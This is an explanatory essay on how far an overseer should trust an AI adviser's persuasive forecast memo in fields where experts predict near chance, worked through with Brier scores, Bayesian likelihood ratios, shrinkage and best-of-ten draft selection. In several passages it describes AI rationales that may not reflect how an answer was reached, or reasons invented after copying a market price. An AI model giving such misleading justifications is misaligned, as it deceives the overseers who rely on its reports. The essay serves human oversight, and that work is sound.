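# How much weight a good argument deserves where experts predict little better than chance

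## What an overseer is judging, and what near-chance prediction means

Forecasters in politics, finance and intelligence work assign probabilities to future events and usually write down their reasons. In some of these fields, the probabilities have a poor record. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock had professionals forecast up to five years ahead from 1988, on questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence or a coup would remove Gorbachev. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. A *near-chance domain* is a field like this, where the best available forecasts are only slightly more accurate than guessing or a simple baseline. AI systems can now write a fluent, well-sourced case for almost any forecast in such a field, and their users have to decide how much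 the quality of that case should count.

Suppose a foreign ministry asks an AI adviser in December 2026 whether the governing party of a mid-sized country will lose power by the end of 2029. The adviser puts the probability at 85% and attaches a nine-page memo covering polling, the electoral calendar, a split in the cabinet, and what happened to other governments after similar inflation. Every link works and the argument is coherent. The official who reads the memo and decides whether to rely on the AI's conclusion is the *overseer*. A program that screens such advice can also be an overseer. The memo is the *rationale*, the written case that a reader receives for a forecast or judgment.

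### Three questions that look like one

An overseer who asks whether the memo is good might be asking whether its cited facts are right, whether it shows what produced the 85%, or whether the 85% is accurate.

Checking a memo's facts is the easy part, since an overseer can open the polls and read the electoral law. This can rule out invented evidence but not selective evidence, because an accurate memo can still omit the four polls that point the other way.

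Finding out where the 85% came from is harder. The text a model generates while working towards an answer, its *reasoning trace*, may differ from the rationale it then presents. Neither is necessarily *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, and researchers need experiments to find out whether it is. In specialised forecasting systems, the design itself can separate the rationale from the final number. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post of July 2026, describes the system from the company Cassi AI that then led the institute's public ranking. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from an ensemble of models. Another language model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. *AIA Forecaster*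 (2025), a technical report on a different system, describes supervisor agents that resolve disagreements and a statistical correction for models' tendency to hedge towards 50%. A correction that doubles the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against) would turn 70% into 84%, so a memo that argued well for 70% would accompany a forecast of 84%, which no one had argued for.

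Accuracy is also separate from whether a system reports its reasoning honestly. A system could be quite accurate by copying a betting market's price and inventing its reasons afterwards. It could also be completely honest about its reasoning and still be wrong, as people often are.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy drew a similar distinction in a 1993 essay. He separated a forecast's consistency (how well it matches the forecaster's own best judgment) from its quality (how well it matches what happened) and its value (how much it helps someone make a decision). A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, for example, has high quality but little value. This account of the essay comes from a summary by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group that works on scoring weather forecasts.

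### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't show whether an 85% forecast was right or wrong, because events with a true chance of 85% fail to happen 15% of the time. Judging accuracy requires many forecasts and a few technical terms.

The *base rate* is how often events of this kind happen, before considering the details of the case. If governing parties in comparable countries lose power within three years 30% of the time (an invented figure), then a forecast of 85% implies that this country is very unusual. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 85%, about 85% of them happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either skill without the other. In this example, a forecaster who answers 30% for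 every country is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. One who says 60% before every fall from power and 40% before every survival discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

The usual measure of overall accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, averaged over forecasts:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect foresight and 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer. The table shows scores for three forecasts of one event. Its last column gives the average score if the true chance is 70%.

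| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

Raising a forecast from 70% to 95% improves its Brier score by less than 0.09 if the event happens and worsens it by more than 0.41 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% therefore does best by writing 70%, and would do worse on average by writing 95% than by writing 50%. The ministry's adviser will score 0.0225 or 0.7225, depending on the outcome.

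Published scores may use a different scale from the one used here. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors over every possible outcome, which doubles the score of a yes-or-no question and makes 2 the worst result. Mellers and colleagues use that older scale, on which a 75% forecast that comes true scores 0.125 instead of 0.0625.

### Near chance compared with what?

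"Chance" can mean several different baselines, and forecasters regularly beat one while losing to another.

Uniform guessing is the weakest baseline. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random does worse, at about one third. The base rate is harder to beat. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would do best by writing 30% every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's scale or 0.21 on the modern one. In general, if a fraction $b$ of events happen, always stating $b$ scores $b(1-b)$. For events that happen 5% of the time, this is 0.0475, which looks excellent but takes no knowledge of any individual case.

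Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show how much the choice of baseline matters. They gave six language models yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, without search or any context beyond the question. On the roughly 1,500 later questions, the base rate scored 0.216, where lower is better. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, which is better than a coin flip but worse than forecasting the base rate every time without reading the question. A larger Qwen model scored 0.210, statistically no different from the base rate, while four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. These are older models without access to news, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems with search, but the base rate is still a useful baseline for those systems.

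Li and colleagues also use a decomposition of the Brier score that Murphy published in 1973, and it gives "near chance" a more exact meaning:

$$BS = REL - RES + UNC$$

$REL$ is the calibration error. $RES$, or resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate events into groups with different outcome rates. $UNC$ is $b(1-b)$, the score from always forecasting the base rate $b$. In a near-chance domain nobody achieves much resolution, which limits how often anyone can be justifiably confident. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, $REL$ is zero and $RES$ equals the variance of the forecasts. Suppose the base rate is 30%, so $UNC$ is 0.21, and the field's best forecasters are perfectly calibrated and score 0.19. The variance of their forecasts is then 0.02, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. By Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how much of a distribution can lie far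 above its mean, at most one in sixteen of their forecasts can be 85% or higher. An adviser that gives forecasts of 85% or higher much more often than that on the same questions is either miscalibrated or better than everyone else in the field.

Another baseline is "no change", which meteorologists call persistence. It is hard to beat where things mostly stay as they are, as in armed conflict. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) says that researchers had become much better at predicting that wars and peace would continue, but that even sophisticated models still failed to anticipate shifts in the level of killing. The competition therefore asked entrants to predict changes in fatalities up to six months ahead. The models beat a baseline, so these changes were somewhat predictable at that range.

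Simple statistical models can also be hard to beat. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a tuned single-layer linear model matched many far more complex neural networks at predicting numerical series. For questions about events, it lists as comparisons crowds of ordinary forecasters, then "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), and market prices.

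The market price is often the hardest baseline to beat. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, supplies a recent price with each question it takes from a prediction platform. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entrants against the price they had been given. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median do beat it significantly without the correction, and Dominus thinks the uncorrected test is fair for them because other people had singled them out beforehand. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

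The institute and Dominus use different baselines, so the institute can report that several AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters while Dominus finds that almost everyone does worse than the market.

A comparison with the market price needs to specify the date of that price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models with both the closing price, which reflects news up to the moment the question resolves, and the price on the day a model's training data ends. Only the second comparison is fair for a model without search. The kind of question also matters. In *TimeSeek* (2026), when Claude differed from the market by more than 20 points, it beat the market in 81% of cases where the price was close to a toss-up, but in only 20% where traders largely agreed.

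The time horizon is the more serious difficulty for the ministry. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how their performance declines on other kinds. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years out, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved ones skew towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making this point, but a question with a three-year horizon does take three years to score.

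### Unpredictable, or only unpredicted

Experts can predict poorly because nobody could do better, or because they lack useful data or theory. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) compares a die roll with the return of a comet. Better data and theory made the return of comets predictable, but even someone who understands a die perfectly can expect to predict only one roll in six correctly.

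They put this in a formula. Let $S$ be the outcome and $Q$ everything relevant that anyone could know beforehand. The share of variation that remains once $Q$ is known is

$$F = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

and the best possible forecaster explains $1-F$ of the variation. For the comet $F$ is near 0, and for the die it is near 1. The trouble is that nobody observes $Q$. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter, with far more data than social scientists normally have, and their best model explained less than half of the variation. That could have been the model's fault. They then simulated a similar network and found that much better prediction was possible with perfect advance knowledge, but that small errors in that knowledge brought the limit down sharply. They concluded that the realistic ceiling was not far above what they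 had reached.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) disputes this way of talking, arguing that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to some set of information, and that no one can know whether the next dataset will make it easier to predict. This seems logically right, but it doesn't much help an official who has only today's information. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), however, suggests that in some settings researchers can estimate the irreducible error separately from the error due to imperfect learning.

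Consistency is a partial test of whether accurate political forecasts are luck, because people who were merely lucky would not stay accurate. Mellers and colleagues followed 743 forecasters over 199 questions and two years. They identified the 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups' accuracy on the remaining questions still differed by more than half a standard deviation. This means that some of what the weaker forecasters missed was predictable. But the questions stayed open for only 109 days on average, so the result may not hold for forecasts three years ahead.

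Some fields also stay uncertain because people work to keep them that way. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the example of sports leagues, which use measures such as salary caps to stop results becoming obvious. Adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on who is playing at home improves it by 0.8 percentage points, and the betting market adds another 0.4.

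The distinction matters for the 85%, and the experts' poor record is compatible with either explanation. If the fate of a government three years out is mostly chance, no memo can justify a number far from the base rate, however good its sources. But if experts have been overlooking usable evidence, an AI that reads everything might have found it.

### Why a forecast cannot be checked like a proof

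An overseer is in a much stronger position when judging a mathematical proof. A reader or a proof-checking program can go through it line by line, and if every line follows, the theorem is true, however the author found the argument and whether or not the write-up describes the search honestly. Checking a computer program is less conclusive, since tests can miss a bug, but someone can run the program today and look at the output.

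Forecasts lack this property even when every step is sound. One more true fact can make a forecast badly wrong, whereas adding a true premise to a valid proof never overturns the conclusion. Suppose the ministry's memo is right about the polls, the cabinet and the inflation, but omits that the courts have just barred the only popular opposition leader from standing. An estimate of 85% is then far too high, even though a fact-checker would find nothing false in the memo.

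The facts also don't determine a single probability. Two careful analysts can accept the whole memo and arrive at 60% and 85%, and no rule of inference will show which of them made a mistake. Long arguments make this worse because uncertainty compounds with each step, even if the writing sounds confident throughout. If a conclusion needs five steps to hold, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only about 59%.

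The same adviser could probably also have written nine persuasive pages on why the government will survive. To the extent that it could, the memo's *likelihood ratio* (how much more probable such a memo is if the government will fall than if it will not) is close to 1. A mathematician never faces this problem, because a false theorem has no valid proof. Waiting until the end of 2029 will give the ministry only a single yes or no, and even a forecast that was exactly right would have had a 15% chance of a no.

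## How far a good argument should move a belief: the theory

How much the ministry's memo should count depends on its likelihood ratio. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let $H$ be a claim about the adviser's forecast, for instance that it is better than the base rate, and let $G$ be the observation that the overseer finds the rationale good. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $H$ after reading, and also the probability that $H$ is false:

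$$P(H \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(G)} \qquad P(\bar H \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid \bar H)\,P(\bar H)}{P(G)}$$

Dividing one by the other removes $P(G)$ and leaves the rule in odds form:

$$\frac{P(H \mid G)}{P(\bar H \mid G)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)} \times \frac{P(G \mid H)}{P(G \mid \bar H)}$$

The odds after reading equal the odds before reading (the *prior* odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 10% is odds of 1/9.

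The memo's quality matters in this formula only if memos of that quality accompany true claims and false claims at different rates. If 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones come with an excellent memo, the ratio is 1, and an excellent memo should leave the overseer's belief unchanged. If an unimpressive feature appears in 3% of memos for true claims and 1% of memos for false ones, finding it triples the odds that the claim is true. Someone who reads a single memo observes neither percentage, however closely they read, so the ratio has to come from other cases.

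The prior also has to include everything the official already knew. If the official has followed the same polls all year, the memo's paragraph about them adds no new evidence, however well the adviser wrote it.

### When being convinced is no evidence

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a reader whose ratio is 1. When young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. This stopped when he read other fringe authors, several of whom were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. One traced Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and went back to believing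 archaeology professors. He says this is the correct Bayesian response, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, convincingness is no evidence and a reader should keep the prior.

Reading rival cranks was a rough way to measure the ratio, and an overseer can easily use the same method. Suppose the ministry asks its adviser for four memos supporting four incompatible outcomes, and all four are equally convincing. At most one of those outcomes can happen, so at least three of the memos have false conclusions.

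Alexander thinks that acting on every good argument is a mistake for most people, most of the time. He still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. People who never learned to resist good arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but he admits that they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody accepts is wrong.

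In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that a ratio of 1 merely restates the reader's ignorance, and said the remedy is to learn how to filter arguments. Another wanted to separate understanding an argument from being unable to answer it, since only being unable to answer it leaves a person open to manipulation. A third pointed out that people who become known as persuadable attract unsavoury characters. That seems to apply to a ministry that acts on whichever memo is most convincing, because anyone who wants to influence it knows to write a convincing memo.

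Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended the opposite emphasis in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener should obviously believe the geologist more. But if both present full technical cases of equal quality, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage. Yudkowsky draws this as a causal chain:

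truth → quality of the argument → what the expert believes

An expert's belief is evidence because it points back to arguments, which point back to the truth. Someone who has already examined the arguments learns nothing more from the belief:

$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument, expert}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument})$$

The same is true of nightfall if a sprinkler runs only at night and wets the path. The path is more likely to be slippery at night, but once someone knows that the sprinkler is on, also knowing that it is night doesn't help them predict whether the path is slippery. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

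Yudkowsky attaches conditions to this result. The listener must know enough to follow the technical case, since otherwise the arguments are "just impressive noises". The speaker must also have given the whole case, including every inference and source that mattered. He concedes that authority always deserves some weight, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out.

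Alexander and Yudkowsky therefore agree on the mathematics, but Alexander has in mind a reader who can't tell good arguments from bad ones, and Yudkowsky has in mind one who can. In a near-chance domain, an overseer needs to know more than which kind of reader they are, because the first arrow in Yudkowsky's chain is weak even for a skilled reader. A fact about rocks has already left traces for a geologist to find. The fall of a government in 2029 can be connected with a memo written in 2026 only through things that already exist when the memo is written, such as the polls and the cabinet split. If these do little to determine the outcome, even a perfect reader of political arguments has a ratio close to 1.

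AI can further weaken the link between how good an argument is and whether its conclusion is true, since a model can start from a conclusion and write the argument for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems are now more persuasive than skilled people. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, describes the effect as "undercutting defeat". An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop treating something as evidence for a conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, learning that a thermometer is broken is a reason to disregard the fever it shows, but not a reason to think the patient is well.

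An overseer can ignore how convincing a memo sounds and still use the facts in it. If the memo reports that the courts have barred the main opposition leader from standing, the official can confirm this and then ask how often governments have fallen after such a ban. That fact has its own likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on who reported it or how well they wrote. An overseer who refused to read rationales would miss that fact. The rest of the theory is about the overall impression that the case is a good one, once the overseer has accounted for the checkable facts.

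### From a correlation to a likelihood ratio

Researchers usually report how well the quality of rationales tracks the accuracy of forecasts as a *quality–accuracy correlation*, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1. Converting $r$ into a likelihood ratio takes the simplifying assumption that half of all forecasts beat the baseline and that overseers judge half of all rationales good.

Take 200 forecasts on these terms, with $r = 0.2$. Of the 100 that beat the baseline, 60 have good rationales, and of the 100 that don't, 40 do. The ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. This works because, when both splits are even, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables equals the difference between the two proportions, here 0.6 − 0.4. In general,

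$$P(G \mid H) = 0.5 + \frac{r}{2}, \qquad P(G \mid \bar H) = 0.5 - \frac{r}{2}, \qquad LR = \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

| $r$ | Good rationale if the claim is true | Good rationale if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A belief of 50% becomes | A belief of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.1 | 52.5% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 3 | 75% | 25% |

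To see where the 14% comes from, multiply the prior odds of 1/9 by 1.5 to get 1/6, which is one chance in seven.

Suppose the overseer states a probability that each forecast beats the baseline, and those probabilities are graded with the Brier score. With $r = 0.2$, an overseer who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who says 60% after a good rationale and 40% after a bad one scores 0.24, so ignoring the rationales worsens the score by only 0.01. An overseer who says 90% after a good rationale scores 0.33 on those cases, which is 0.09 worse than saying 60%. At this correlation, overreacting that much to a good rationale therefore worsens the score about nine times as much as ignoring it. At $r = 0.5$, ignoring rationales worsens the score by about 0.06, while saying 90% after a good one worsens it by only about 0.02.

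The ratio depends heavily on the assumption of even splits. With $r$ still at 0.2 and half of the forecasts still beating the baseline, strict overseers might judge only 10% of rationales good. Good rationales would then accompany 16% of the better forecasts and 4% of the others, and the ratio would rise to 4. If overseers judged 90% of rationales good, the figures would be 96% and 84%, and the ratio would fall to 1.14. Fluent AI writing probably pushes overseers towards the lenient case, because nearly every memo meets their standard. A stricter standard would help if the correlation held, but it might not.

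Correlations between continuous ratings need more caution, because sorting the ratings into "good" and "bad" loses information. If quality and accuracy both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2, splitting each at its midpoint gives a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 1.5. An outstanding rationale, two standard deviations above average, would have a ratio of only about 1.9.

In the table, the overseer is updating the claim "this forecast beats the baseline", meaning that forecasts like it would score better on average over many questions. An overseer who confused this with the claim "the government will fall" would multiply the odds of a fall by 1.5 because of a good memo.

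A simplified version of the ministry's case shows the difference. Suppose that either the adviser has found something real, and 85% is the right probability, or it has not, and the base rate of 30% is right. In a near-chance domain the official might give the adviser a 10% chance of having found something. Before judging the memo's quality, the official's probability that the government will fall is then

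$$0.10 \times 85\% + 0.90 \times 30\% = 35.5\%$$

A good nine-page rationale with a ratio of 1.5 raises the 10% to 14%, which raises the probability of a fall by a little over two points, to about 38%.

### Shrinking the forecast itself

We can reach a similar answer by starting with a forecast and working out how much less extreme it should be. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) discuss an editor who says that only one novel in twenty has impressed them more than the manuscript on their desk. If asked how well it will sell, the editor will probably predict that its sales will be in the top 5%. People make predictions as extreme as their impressions, even when they would readily admit that impressions predict sales badly.

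Their remedy has five steps. The forecaster picks a class of similar cases, finds the average and spread of outcomes in that class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, works out how predictable such outcomes are, and then moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{base rate} + r \times (\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{base rate})$$

For a quantity such as sales, the class average takes the place of the base rate. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an expert's intuition says 12,000. The expert expects to pick the better seller in 80% of pairs of manuscripts. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough correlation by doubling the proportion and subtracting 1, which inverts the table's $0.5 + r/2$ and gives 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800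 copies. If impressions had no relation to sales, $r$ would be 0 and the publisher should predict 4,000 for every book, however much they liked it.

For the ministry, the base rate is 30% and the forecast is 85%, so the adjusted estimate is 41% if $r$ is 0.2 and about 33% if $r$ is 0.05.

This $r$ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, not the quality–accuracy correlation. An adviser could forecast very well but write equally polished memos for good and bad forecasts. Its forecasts would then need little shrinking, but a reader couldn't use the polish of the memos to tell which ones to trust.

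The formula is also too severe for some advisers. It assumes that intuitive estimates vary as much as the outcomes do, but probabilities usually vary less, because every outcome is either 0 or 1. The standard regression formula multiplies $r$ by the standard deviation of the outcomes and divides by that of the forecasts. With a base rate of 30%, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 46 points. If the adviser's forecasts average 30% with a standard deviation of 25 points, the multiplier is 0.37 instead of 0.2, and the 85% shrinks to about 50%. An overseer therefore needs to know how often an adviser makes extreme forecasts before deciding how much to discount any one of them.

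Experts may object that shrunken forecasts will almost never predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but reply that fallible forecasters can catch a few exceptional cases only if they label many ordinary ones exceptional too. They also say that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. The statistics behind it are standard, but that doesn't show that officials could follow the five steps and forecast better as a result.

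### Strength and weight

Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin argued that a striking memo is so hard to discount because people respond mainly to the *strength* of evidence, which is how extreme it is, and less to its *weight*, which is how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate is strong but has little weight.

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, enclosed a draft of their paper. In one experiment, 16 Stanford students considered a spun coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side that is. They saw samples of spins and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. With $h$ heads and $t$ tails in $n$ spins, and no initial reason to favour either side, the correct answer is

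$$\log\frac{P(\text{heads bias})}{P(\text{tails bias})} = n \times \frac{h-t}{n} \times \log\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

The number of spins is the weight, and the lopsidedness of the sample is the strength. They count equally, and their product is the surplus of heads over tails, which is all that affects the odds. Each surplus head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A good rationale at $r = 0.2$ therefore moves the odds exactly as much as one surplus head.

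| Sample | Correct probability of a heads bias | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 heads, 1 tail | 60% | 63% |
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 77% | 85% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

Five heads out of five and 19 out of 33 support a heads bias equally well, but the students found five out of five far more convincing. Strength influenced their answers nearly six times as much as weight. That ratio is only rough, because it comes from a small group and an unpublished draft.

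Readers can see a rationale's strength in its confident tone, the number of sources and the way all the evidence points in one direction. Its weight is how reliably rationales of this kind have gone with accurate forecasts, which the text doesn't show. If people underrate weight even when an experimenter tells them the number of spins, they will probably do worse when they have no such figure.

Tversky and Griffin also found that people neglect the alternative hypothesis. They told 50 students about two types of coin and asked which type had produced a sample of seven heads in twelve spins. One type landed heads 60% of the time. When the other was a fair coin, the correct probability that the sample came from the heads-biased coin was 54%, and the students' median answer was 55%. When the other landed tails 75% of the time, the correct probability rose to 95%, but the median answer was only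 65%. The students judged how well the sample fitted the heads-biased coin and largely ignored how badly it fitted the other one. An official who asks only whether the memo fits a coming fall from power makes the same mistake.

People tend to overreact to very weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, had 500 people guess which of two decks a card had come from, and varied how informative the card was, from almost useless to nearly decisive. Participants reacted too little to strong signals and too much to weak ones. The switch came at a signal that should move a person from 50% to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Participants treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. Ratios of 1.1 and 1.5 both fall in the range where people overreact, though the errors there were modest.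 On the fitted curve, people treat a true ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16. But participants could see exactly how many cards of each suit the decks contained.

When participants could buy cards, they also bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. An overseer might similarly keep asking for more explanation when a few more scored forecasts would be more useful. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers a model to explain this, in which people start with a sense of how informative evidence usually is and adjust it only partly for the case in front of them. Officials who have spent their careers reading arguments about law or budgets, where a careful argument often indicates a sound conclusion, might bring that expectation to three-year political forecasts.

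### A ceiling on justified confidence

An overseer can learn something from the adviser's number before reading a word of the rationale. Suppose the base rate is 50% and the best possible forecaster could explain 2% of the variation in outcomes, which is closer to chance than the earlier example of a field whose best forecasters score 0.19. Let $p$ be the ideal probability for each question, the one a perfect reasoner would give using everything anyone could know today. Because these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score simplifies to a split between what they capture and what stays uncertain:

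$$b(1-b) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)]$$

Augenblick and colleagues use the same identity to test whether markets overreact. The identity implies that a rational person's beliefs can move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. Someone who expects to remain almost as uncertain must therefore expect to stay close to the base rate.

Here $b(1-b)$ is 0.25, and 2% of that is 0.005. The standard deviation of the ideal probabilities is the square root of 0.005, or about 7 percentage points, so most of them lie around 43% to 57%. Even the ideal forecaster would pick the right side of a yes-or-no question at most 57% of the time.

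A forecast of 90% is more than five standard deviations from the base rate. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 3% of ideal probabilities can be that high, whatever their distribution. If they roughly follow a bell curve, almost none are. For the ministry's question, with a base rate of 30% and the same 2%, at most 1.4% of ideal probabilities can reach 85%.

This is why a rationale that ends in a 90% forecast gives readers a reason to distrust it. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be ideal or overconfident, and that overconfident advisers say 90% or more on 20% of questions, while ideal ones do so on at most 3%. Such a forecast then has a likelihood ratio of at most 3/20 in favour of the adviser being ideal, which lowers the chance of that from 50% to at most about 13%. If the rationale is also good, with a ratio of 1.5, the chance rises to at most about 18%. A plain memo with a forecast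 of 58% would have made the adviser look more trustworthy.

A reasonable objection is that 2% is an average over the whole field, and nearly everything predictable may sit in a few unusual questions. A field where ideal probabilities are 90% or 10% on 3% of the questions, and 50% on the rest, also has about 2% of its variation predictable. The ministry's question could be one of those few. If so, something should set it apart from ordinary questions, such as a court ruling, a signed coalition agreement or a resignation letter, and the rationale should include it. Polls, inflation and cabinet splits are present in many countries whose governments survive, so a memo based only on those does not explain why this question belongs to the 3%.

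The 2% ceiling is an assumption until someone measures it. If AI systems find evidence that everyone has missed in a given field, the ceiling for that field rises. An overseer should raise the assumed figure when scored forecasts show this, but not because of a persuasive memo.

### The best of ten drafts

So far the adviser has written one memo. A language model can just as easily write ten, and the system around it can forward only the best one.

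Suppose an overseer would judge a single draft good 30% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. One good draft then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the system makes ten independent attempts and shows the overseer a good one whenever it has one, the overseer learns only that at least one of the ten was good:

$$LR = \frac{1-0.7^{10}}{1-0.8^{10}} = \frac{0.972}{0.893} \approx 1.09$$

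The memo is identical to the one the adviser would have written on a first attempt, but it should now move a belief of 50% only to 52%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.35 with three attempts and almost exactly 1 with thirty.

Drafts from one model resemble each other, so they aren't independent, and ten near-copies carry roughly the information of one. The true ratio for the best of ten therefore probably lies between 1.09 and 1.5. Training a model on readers' approval is another form of selection. It favours text that readers find convincing, and it could raise the share of good drafts for true and false claims alike. If 95% of drafts for true claims and 93% of drafts for false ones were good, even a single unselected draft would have a ratio of only 1.02.

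Something similar happens in human debate. In the LessWrong discussion, several people noted that able people rarely defend fringe views with bad arguments, so the fringe views a reader encounters look better argued than a fair sample would.

Selection also makes failure informative. If ten independent attempts produce no good draft, the ratio is $0.7^{10}/0.8^{10}$, or about 0.26, which lowers a belief of 50% to 21%. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) found that people already reason this way about a motivated speaker. In the study's game, a contestant saw five sticks that were hidden from a judge, then showed the judge one to suggest that the sticks were long on average, or in other rounds short. Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their most favourable stick. When those participants saw one that was only slightly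 favourable, their belief moved the other way, to about 35 on a 100-point scale. If that was the best stick available, the others were presumably worse. By the same reasoning, a weak memo from a fluent AI that tried hard to support a claim should lower an overseer's confidence by much more than an excellent memo should raise it.

An overseer who controls the system can recover some of the evidence lost by seeing only the best draft. If the overseer sees all ten drafts, each good one multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each poor one by 0.875, so four good drafts out of ten give a ratio of about 2.3, and only one good draft gives about 0.45. The overseer can also request one memo for the claim and one against it. If the drafts are independent, and each memo has a 30% chance of being good when its side is right and a 20% chance when its side is wrong, then a good memo in favour and a poor one against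 give a ratio of 0.24/0.14, or about 1.7. If both memos are good, the ratio is exactly 1.

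## Scored records of human and AI forecasters in politics

The calculations so far have used invented figures for how predictable politics is. The best-known attempt to measure it is the study of almost twenty years described in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2017, new edition of a 2005 book). Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review on Jason Collins's blog.

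A typical question had three possible outcomes. For example, a governing party might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated how likely each outcome was from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so ratings of 7, 2 and 1 meant 70%, 20% and 10%.

This format explains why sources disagree about the size of the study. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* reports 82,361 predictions, while You On AI Encyclopedia's *Expert Political Judgment* reports 28,000. A third of 82,361 is about 27,450, so the larger number almost certainly counts individual probabilities and the smaller one counts answered questions, or about 97 per expert. Experts often answered the same questions, so there were fewer separate events than answered questions.

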